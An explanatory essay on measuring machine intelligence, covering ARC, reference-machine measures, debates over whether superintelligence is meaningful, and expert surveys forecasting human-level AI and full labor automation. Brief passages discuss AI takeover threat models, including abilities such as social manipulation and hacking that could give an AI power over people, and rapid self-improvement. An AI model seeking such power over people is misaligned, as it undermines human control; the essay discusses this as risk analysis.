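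Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, updates the idea by using a language model as the reference machine. A program is an instruction in English, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and its length in bits depends on how predictable its words are to the model. The difficulty of a sequence is the length of the hint with the fewest bits that lets the reference model continue it correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes in doing so. As in ADeLe, a model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

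Twelve language models took the test. On the 51 sequences that Qwen3-14B, a small model, could certify, success rates were lower for harder sequences, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For the ten models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, test scores and index scores correlated at 0.76.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other small models as the reference machine. He reports where each fitted curve crosses success rates of two-thirds and one-third, and the halfway point gives the ability in bits:

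| Reference machine | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 239 | 221 | 205 | 203 | 121 |
| Qwen3-14B | 160 | 151 | 144 | 141 | 87 |
| Phi-4 | 152 | 153 | 142 | 152 | 78 |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads with either Qwen machine but is level with two Claude models when Phi-4 is the reference. Haiku is far behind the other four every time. The choice of machine therefore matters for close comparisons but not for wide gaps, at least among these three machines. (The figures are rough. Each machine certified a different set of sequences, the top scores in the first row are beyond the hardest sequence in its set, and Opus and Fable used a fallback to reduce refusals.)

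No people took this test either, and it no longer meets the original aim of being independent of humans, because the reference machines learned from human writing. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the sequences favour English and Western culture.

### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks an intelligence scale should be openly tied to humans. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every mind on one absolute scale. He also objects to judging intelligence by skill, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

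Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the score is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system already contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that it can't get from its priors and from what worked in training.

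Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.2 for both. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, which gives 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The second has priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 0.2, which gives 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The second needed less experience but counts as half as intelligent, because it started with more knowledge of the solution.

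Legg and Hutter's measure rewards learning quickly during the test, but it doesn't account for how the agent got its abilities or how much computing it uses. They accept that an impossibly large table of prepared answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Chollet would give such a table almost no credit, because it would already contain the solutions.

Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will cope with an unfamiliar job than for finding out what it can do now, when there is little reason to care how it learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a sensible middle position, doubting that intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepting that efficient learning is a sign of it.

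### Why he starts from human knowledge

Chollet argues that every learner, including people, is good only within some range of problems. People can find a nearly shortest route between a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They handle puzzles in two dimensions well, in three less well, and in four hardly at all. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb but not survive for long on Venus.

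If no intelligence is universal, a tester has to choose a range of tasks. Chollet thinks human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully, though he admits that the value placed on one range over another is "entirely subjective".

A fair comparison also requires people and AI systems to start with similar knowledge, since measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. Chollet bases his test, ARC, on four kinds of knowledge that people seem to have from birth: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The first version had 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. For each puzzle, the test-taker sees about three worked examples, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or schooling.

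ARC doesn't calculate the formula, which also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Hernández-Orallo objects that the theory plays "no operative role" in ARC, because people designed most of the puzzles by hand and human performance sets their difficulty.

### What each measure makes of a jagged system

Both approaches would give a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but for different reasons. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that remembers which actions were rewarded, because that program can do something useful in a huge number of simple environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who worked out how to make a machine play chess.

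Today's language models are harder to place on this scale because the choice of reference machine determines how much weight each environment gets. On a simple machine, an environment made of realistic photographs would need a very long program, so it would have almost no weight. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the flag would hardly affect its Legg-Hutter score, and people's eyesight would add little to theirs. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Everyday scenes would then need shorter programs and carry more weight, so the same mistake would lower the model's score more.

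Chollet's measure could help explain why a profile is jagged, since some of the peaks may be in subjects where developers supplied the most training. But heavy training doesn't necessarily explain every peak. The famous open problems that AI systems solved in mathematics probably had high generalisation difficulty, since the solutions were new. Nobody has measured the systems' priors and experience well enough to say whether they were efficient learners.

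Under Chollet's 2019 rules, GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 would not settle whether it is more intelligent than a person. He wrote that systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, and Astra has learned from far more text than anyone could read. But most of that text is irrelevant to the puzzles, and his formula barely penalises irrelevant knowledge. The result is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that it would learn them faster than a person who started with the same knowledge.

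## The multidimensionality objection to superintelligence, and the replies

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The debate about it has relied less on Legg and Hutter's formula for ranking every possible mind than on a drawing of a horizontal line. A mouse is near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein, and then a long empty stretch. Critics object that minds don't fit on a line, so it makes no sense to say that a machine could be further along it than Einstein.

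### The line from mouse to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew intelligence as a line in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* and put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on it. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top, because people only deal socially with other people. But the village idiot's brain has the same parts as Einstein's, and Yudkowsky thought the difference in design between them was tiny compared with the difference between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar line in *Superintelligence* (2014).

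If the human range is that narrow, AI might cross it suddenly. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). Someone who spaces the milestones evenly might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's spacing, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January, which would leave no time to prepare.

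The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the line at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was measuring differences in brain design, and Hofstadter was presumably thinking of what Einstein achieved. Both could be right, because a small difference in design can produce a large difference in results.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

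AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at tasks where machines have already caught up with people. It collected early figures in *The range of human intelligence* and later published histories of individual tasks, including *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The time machines took to cross the human range in English draughts comes from a summary by AI Impacts (2020).

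| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of 1300 | 2800 (world champion) | about 40 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | about 21 years |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Most of these crossings were very gradual. Go programs took at most 19 years to reach a beginner's level and more than 30 to get from there to the top, so crossing the human range took longer than reaching it. Progress on photographs fits Yudkowsky's view much better, since software took over 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one.

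Alexander suggests that the worst human chess players may play about as badly as anyone can, because our brains evolved for other things. The human range would then cover nearly the whole of chess ability, leaving no room for a mouse to rank below the worst human players. By contrast, nearly everyone recognises objects well, so a machine would have to improve a lot before it reached the human range. He doubts that this is the full explanation, because driving should suit our brains too, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

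In recent cases, AI systems have often passed human level faster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, machine-learning systems often went from 10% of human level to above human level in a few years. On ARC-AGI-3, the same rise took about five months.

These times don't show how wide the human range is, because they depend on how much money and computing power people put into each task. The similarity of human brains doesn't show it either. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can drive at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. The fast cars may be better-made copies of the same design. An engineer whose car is nearly as fast as the slowest ones can't conclude that it will soon match the fastest.

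Another of Alexander's explanations, closer to the critics' objection, is that a machine may look average only because its strengths and weaknesses cancel out, without being at "human level" in anything. His example was a self-driving car that had quicker reflexes than any person and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or an animal in the road. He found it surprising that such averages fell within the human range so often. A reader replied that people only hold contests against machines when both sides have a chance, which probably explains part of the pattern.

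### The objection and its main versions

The argument against the line goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others.
2. To call one mind smarter than another overall, someone has to weight those abilities.
3. There is no correct set of weights, and different reasonable sets give different rankings.
4. So "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning.
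5. Arguments about superintelligence depend on that phrase, so they fail.

The computer scientist Davis (2014) made a limited version of this argument in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book. The book includes equations for the growth of intelligence that treat it as a single quantity. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thought that Bostrom's prediction of a quick jump from human to superhuman intelligence depended on it and was much weaker without it.

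The writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website, The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He argued that if intelligence were a single dimension, someone should be able to rank the intelligence of a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and that nobody can. He rejected the ladder of nature for the same reason, and expected AI to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

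Kelly also predicted that no single AI would be better than people at everything they do. He compared AI to industrial machines, which can collectively outrun, outlift and outcut anyone, although no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The prediction is worth debating, but it doesn't fit well with his first claim. If a machine could in principle be better than people at everything, then "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning, and Kelly is really arguing that no machine will be smarter than humans in that sense.

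The most careful version of the objection is in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and nothing in nature determines how to divide them up or how much each should count. People do well in a small share of them. We can't detect electrical fields in water, and almost all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea. If we call a machine unintelligent for failing in our surroundings, we should also call humans unintelligent for failing in a dolphin's.

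Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a sophisticated formula, including one that penalises serious weaknesses, could give a system an intelligence score of, say, 3.56 according to "Model X". But they think there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because its scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

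Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities in ways that people don't, and they expect it to keep some blind spots. Their main example is software that labels pictures. Researchers can make it mislabel a photograph by changing the image so slightly that nobody sees a difference. A 2019 study found that the software was responding consistently to features that people can't see, though critics have taken such errors as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

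The comparison is fair for an altered photograph, and it is a good reason not to dismiss a model over one silly answer. It is less convincing for the flag and the bookshelf, because nobody designed those scenes to fool a machine. GPT-6 Astra also did far worse than people across the whole set of such questions, so it has a broad weakness in an ordinary ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider. She describes "savant systems", which far exceed people in some areas and fall well below them in others, and counts today's chatbots among them. Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system that behaves just like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. A chatbot would have to become worse at some things to qualify, even after its developers had fixed its weaknesses. AI may therefore never pass through a stage at which it resembles a person, and anyone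 waiting for that stage as a warning could miss the arrival of something much more capable. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome, from which Schneider's term comes.)

### Better at virtually everything

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't mention a total score, and a tester could check it one domain at a time.

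The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly with a baseball example in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and so dominates him in the sense used earlier. He can therefore say that they are better centre fielders than he is without deciding how much each skill counts.

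A reader of Felten's post objected that we know the component skills of centre field far better than those of intelligence. This is true, so testers could disagree about whether a machine had met the definition. But disagreement about which skills to list matters less as the machine's lead grows. If it were far ahead on every proposed list, nobody would need to know which list was right.

The word "virtually" also makes the standard much easier to meet. Suppose there are 100 abilities, and a system has a 99% chance of beating people at each, independently of the others. The chance that it beats them at all 100 is only 37%, but the chance that it beats them at 95 or more is over 99.9%. A system that failed to beat people at one ability would therefore not dominate them, but it could still be superintelligent.

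Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y becomes harder to defend in such a case. Suppose a system leads people by 20 points on 99 abilities and trails them by 40 on the other one. If that weak ability has a share *w* of the total weight, people come out ahead only when

40w > 20(1 − w), which means w > 1/3.

Model Y would have to give more than a third of the total weight to one ability out of a hundred. A critic could do this less obviously by splitting that ability into 50 and leaving the other 99 whole, since 50 out of 149 is just over a third. Dividing up abilities does involve choices, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, but that doesn't mean all divisions are about equally plausible.

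They seem to accept this themselves when they write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If a chess program can be narrower than a person by nearly every plausible measure, then a machine could one day be smarter than a person by nearly every plausible measure of intelligence.

Their prediction of lasting blind spots has a similar gap. They argue that because AI works differently from a brain, people will probably go on outperforming it at some things. Working differently should certainly lead to different mistakes, but a system can still make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose people miss 50 of 1,000 questions about photographs and a machine misses ten, with no question in common. The machine is better at the task, but it would look incompetent on a test made up of only the ten questions it missed, all of which people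 get right.

### Machines larger than humans

In March 2017, Garfinkel and co-authors posted *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satire offering seven arguments that machines can never be larger than people. One closely copies the multidimensionality objection to superintelligence. According to this argument, nobody can say what "human-level largeness" is, because it might refer to height, weight or volume, and people vary in all three. There are also infinitely many ways to measure size, so any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others.

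A cargo ship is taller and heavier than any person and takes up more space, so it is larger, even though largeness has no official definition. The satire therefore refutes the inference that a comparison is meaningless because there are many ways to measure it.

The comparison to a ship doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, because it starts from something we already know is possible. It also doesn't help much with current AI. A lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner, and there may be no answer to which is larger until somebody picks a measure. GPT-6 Astra is similarly ahead of people in some abilities and behind in others, so anyone who calls it simply smarter or less smart than people is relying on a measure they haven't stated.

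### Abilities that rise together

Another reply is that a rough ranking is possible when abilities are correlated. People who are good at sprinting tend to be good at the high jump, so it makes sense to call someone fit, even though one athlete may be the better sprinter and another the better high jumper. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander has defended "strength" as a single quantity on similar grounds.

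The general factor summarizes how mental abilities correlate among people, but that correlation doesn't extend to machines. Physical abilities also correlate among people, yet a forklift can lift more than any athlete and can't jump.

Machines' abilities could still rise together for reasons specific to machines. A learning method that can tell dogs from squirrels can usually tell cats from teapots too, and it would take extra work to build one that failed only on cats. Developers also have reason to improve whatever is worst, just as a carmaker on a budget wouldn't combine a superb engine with a terrible gearbox. And if AI systems start designing their successors, a better designer could improve many abilities at once.

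There is already some evidence of this, such as the large gain on BabyVision between two versions of one small Qwen model. But developers still find it easier to raise scores in mathematics than in philosophy. The correlation reply gives a good reason to rank AI models against one another and some reason to expect their weaknesses to shrink, but very little reason to place today's models above or below people.

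### Humans, chimpanzees and power

Many people who worry about superintelligence care less about how smart a machine is than about what it could do to us. Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The AGI Friday newsletter's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* applies the same idea to chimpanzees. It concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways. But people can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because we let them.

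Judging by outcomes avoids the problem of weights. We don't have to decide how much a chimpanzee's best abilities should count, because we can see which species controls the other's habitat. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, likewise proposes counting only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world.

But the outcome is visible only afterwards, so anyone predicting it has to guess which abilities matter for power, and how much. Davis adds that more intelligence need not bring more power, since brains grew a great deal before humans evolved without giving any animal control of the planet. He asks why a superintelligence would relate to us as we do to mice, when it might relate to us more as an elephant does to a mouse.

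The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out how people became powerful. *There are no free lunches* points out that no individual starting from scratch could have produced humanity's achievements. One person alone in a forest has no great advantage over a troop of chimpanzees. So it may be fairer to ask what thousands of cooperating copies of an AI could do, which no test of a single model measures.

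The power reply works best for speed. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), an article from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, describes AI scientists that think exactly as well as human ones but a million times faster. They could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI replies that saving this much time would be an enormous practical advantage. A faster copy of a mind is also at least as good as the original at every timed mental task, so it can be ranked above the original without choosing how to weight the tasks.

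Thinking speed helps less when the answer depends on the physical world. MIRI acknowledges that if a discovery needs a particle accelerator, the time it takes to build one may limit how quickly the discovery is made. Kelly made the same point about medicine, where reading and reasoning can't replace experiments on living bodies. These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would transform everything in a week, but it could still be more powerful than we are.

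A powerful system could also have serious weaknesses. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whose conversation with the newsletter's author led to the AGI Friday article, expects AI to avoid tasks it does badly, just as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But a system that attempts something very big will run into some of its weaknesses anyway. He thinks a catastrophe could still happen, but that these weaknesses would make it look stranger than most people imagine.

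### Naming the capabilities instead

Some writers avoid the problem by not using a single scale. According to AGI Friday, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoid the term AGI and prefer to discuss the specific capabilities that concern them.

Bostrom had partly done this in 2014. MIRI quotes him as saying that a one-dimensional graph is inessential and that one could use a profile of abilities instead. His book lists the abilities he thinks would give an AI power, including strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technology research. He also warns that if an AI somehow had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might excel at IQ tests and little else.

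The argument for rapid self-improvement can do without a general scale too. MIRI quotes a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that starts from programming ability:

- People can create systems that are better programmers than people.
- Those systems can create still better programmers, and so on.
- Programming ability goes along with various other reasoning abilities.
- So, unless something prevents it, those other abilities will grow very quickly as well.

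This answers Davis's complaint that the argument needs a single quantity called intelligence. But the argument still assumes that other abilities would keep up with programming ability, which MIRI treats as an open question. So far they have kept up unevenly. AI agents now do substantial programming at OpenAI, while one of the company's best models struggles with photographs of flags. An explosion in programming ability might therefore produce a system vastly superhuman at research but still mediocre at other things.

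Naming capabilities gives governments and companies something they can test, but whoever writes the list may miss a dangerous combination. A model that is only fairly good at both hacking and persuasion might cause more harm than a model that excels at just one of them. Separate tests are still much better than a general score for deciding what precautions a model needs.

### Impossible, ill-defined or uneven

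Because intelligence has many dimensions, some people conclude that superintelligence is impossible, others that it is ill-defined, and others that it will arrive unevenly.

To show that superintelligence is impossible, a critic also has to argue that getting better at some things means getting worse at others. Kelly argues that engineers can never optimise every dimension, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss army knife. On his website, The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel asks readers to imagine an organism that survives heat better than deep-sea bacteria, reproduces faster than other bacteria and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Evolution could never produce such a creature, and Hoel thinks a superintelligence is likewise something we can describe but that could never exist.

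The "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics inspired Hoel's argument. They show that if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better than any other on average. Suppose a method sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. If all sequences are equally common, the next digit is 1 as often as it is 0, so no method can beat guessing. In our world, patterns tend to continue, and a method that expects this will do well. Hoel accepts that assumptions like equal weighting limit the theorems, and he relies on the looser principle that getting better in one area generally means getting worse in another.

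Trade-offs of this kind only constrain a mind that is already close to the limit. No carmaker can build a car that is both the fastest and the cheapest, but a new car can easily be faster and cheaper than an old one. One of Hoel's readers similarly argued that the theorems don't stop people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The critics would need evidence that people are near the limit, and there is little. *There are no free lunches* lists constraints on the brain that a computer doesn't share, such as the brain's limited energy supply and the width of the birth canal. It also notes that human mental abilities mostly rise together, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a strict trade-off.

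Hoel's examples are also out of date. In 2017 he described AI as a collection of specialists, with one system to fly the plane and another to filter spam. In a later note he accepted that single systems now do well at many tasks, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. The multidimensionality of intelligence barely supports that claim, because a mind can improve in many dimensions just as it can in one.

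The second conclusion, that superintelligence is ill-defined, is partly right. Whether a system is smarter than humans has no definite answer if it is far ahead in mathematics and far behind in everyday vision. AGI Friday compares this uncertainty to asking on which day a growing baby becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. The comparison understates the problem, because a baby gets better at almost everything and only the date is unclear. With an AI system whose abilities are so uneven, people can know every score and still disagree about whether it is ahead. "Smarter than humans" does become clear enough once a system leads by a wide margin in nearly everything people care about.

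The objection is much better evidence that AI will overtake people unevenly. In his reply to Kelly, Felten argued that if machine intelligence remains a bundle of separate abilities, machines will pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. They had already passed us in chess when he wrote, and have since passed us in some kinds of mathematics, but not yet in judging whether two more books would fit on a shelf. Yudkowsky's line is a poor guide to the order of events because AI solved problems that would have defeated Einstein before it could do things that any village idiot can do.

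## Why forecasts put human-level AI long before full automation of labor

If AI overtakes people at some things years before others, the date of "human-level AI" depends on how a forecaster defines it. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when to expect human-level AI and when to expect full automation of labor. The two events sound nearly identical, but the researchers' combined answers put full automation 69 years later.

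Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the survey. They emailed about 18,500 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. The survey randomly divided people between two questions:

- *High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)* arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast combines 1,714 people's answers.
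- *Full automation of labor (FAOL)* arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation qualifies when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast combines 774 people's answers.

Both questions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116.

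These dates are inconsistent. If machines can do every task in a dentist's job better and more cheaply than a dentist, they can do the dentist's job. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. The FAOL question even calls an occupation a "task" that machines could "carry out" better and more cheaply.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, had found the same contradiction in 2016 among 352 researchers, and it came up again in 2022:

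| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

### How sceptics can move a date by decades

Some of the gap may come from how the researchers combine the survey answers. Each person gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. The published date is the year the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

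Averaging gives a lot of influence to people who think an event will never happen. (The survey entered "never" as 100 million years.) Suppose most people's doubt halves every 24 years, so that they give the event a 50% chance within 24 years and a 75% chance within 48, while a share *s* of people say "never". The average chance after *t* years is then

(1 − s) × (1 − 2^(−t/24)).

| Share who say "never" | Year of 10% chance | Year of 50% chance |
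|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2047 |
| 20% | 2028 | 2057 |
| 40% | 2029 | 2085 |

With 40% sceptics, the 50% date moves by 38 years but the 10% date moves by only two. The 2023 forecasts for HLMI and FAOL follow a similar pattern, ten years apart at 10% and 69 years apart at 50%. The example uses invented shares, but it shows that a typical researcher need not expect a wait of 69 years between the two events. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why people doubt the automation of occupations more than the automation of tasks.

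### The order of the questions

Before answering the FAOL question, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who got the HLMI question did neither. Someone who has just dated the automation of AI research to 2120 can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations, so these preliminary questions could have led to later FAOL dates.

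The 2016 results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. They give the number of years until an even chance of each event, by where respondents took their first degree:

| | HLMI | Truck driver | Surgeon | AI researcher | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 74 | 11 | 41 | 124 | 169 |
| Asia | 30 | 10 | 31 | 109 | 104 |

Researchers from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years but to take 109 years to replace an AI researcher. Most of the gap between human-level AI and full automation therefore appeared when they considered just one occupation. They also expected machines to automate all occupations five years before AI research, even though AI research is itself an occupation. Only 97 people answered the question about full automation of labor that year, so this inconsistency could be noise, but it suggests that respondents didn't check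 whether their own forecasts were consistent.

Wording can change these forecasts. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave its chance within a fixed number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Still, the change in wording only doubles the forecast wait, while going from HLMI to FAOL nearly quadruples it, from 24 years to 93.

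The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question didn't. This difference probably matters less, because in the example above, a 20% chance of a permanent collapse in science would have the same effect as 20% of people saying "never", and would delay the even-odds date by only ten years.

### Physical work

People may picture a "task" as something done at a desk and an "occupation" as something that also needs hands. If so, they would expect full automation of labor to come only once robots can do the physical work. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility, but their other results count against it.

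When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the physical, life and social sciences, with 77. The rest of the top five were management, the arts and healthcare, and only healthcare involves much manual work. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, and to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19. These researchers seem to have thought that their own kind of work would be automated last.

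### Tools, agents and "every task"

I think a better explanation would have to account for why a single desk job seemed so much harder than "every task".

One possible explanation is that respondents read "every task" as "nearly every task" and pictured a system that was better than people at most things but still had gaps.

Suppose each occupation consists of 20 tasks, and a system beats human workers at 99% of all tasks, with its failures spread randomly across occupations. It could fully automate only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of occupations. Someone who counted this system as HLMI would forecast an earlier date for HLMI than for FAOL, which also requires the last 1% of tasks. Those tasks might take decades to automate if they include the hardest work.

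Another answer in the 2023 survey supports this reading. Respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. That is three years later than their date for HLMI, even though HLMI is supposed to cover every task. The two dates may still be consistent, because people hadn't solved these problems either, so a machine could outdo every human worker without solving one. Nobody asked respondents what kind of system they had in mind, so the evidence for this explanation is only indirect.

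The economist Jakub Growiec suggests a related explanation. Automating everything includes automating agency and long-term planning, which he thinks would amount to an AI takeover. Many people think of AI as a tool they control, so they can imagine it doing tasks much more easily than holding every job, including the chief executive's. Forecasters may have both read "every task" loosely and been reluctant to imagine AI in charge, and the list of occupations would have strengthened both tendencies.

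### Feasibility and adoption

Respondents may also have ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and instead estimated when employers would actually replace people. Experts expect those dates to differ. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Most of the experts expected significant progress in AI but no economic transformation in the near term.

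Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain why they expect a long delay. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want researchers to look for ways to speed up testing.

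Growiec expects a much shorter delay, with FAOL coming only slightly after HLMI, because firms compete. If a company automates every job except the top one, its human chief executive slows the firm down, and a rival that has automated that job too may push it out of the market.

Competition can remove a bottleneck only if firms are free to remove it. A software company can automate its managers as soon as it trusts the machines, but a drug company can't skip a trial that the law requires of it and its rivals. Growiec's argument is therefore strongest in lightly regulated industries. In any industry, though, slow adoption would explain the survey's gap only if respondents disregarded their instructions, because the FAOL question was about what machines could do, not what employers would do.

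### How the forecasts have held up

The survey dates from 2023, and AI has since progressed much faster than its respondents expected. In December 2024, AI Impacts again surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

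Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

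Todd and most other forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, but they were right that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Their record is a good reason to think that 2047 is too late for HLMI, but a much weaker reason to bring forward the date at which machines replace most workers. Eighteen months is also a short period for testing either forecast.

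Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one group of forecasters as, roughly, junior AI professionals. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

### Forecasts of separate milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives separate dates for several milestones:

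- *Automated Coder*: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.
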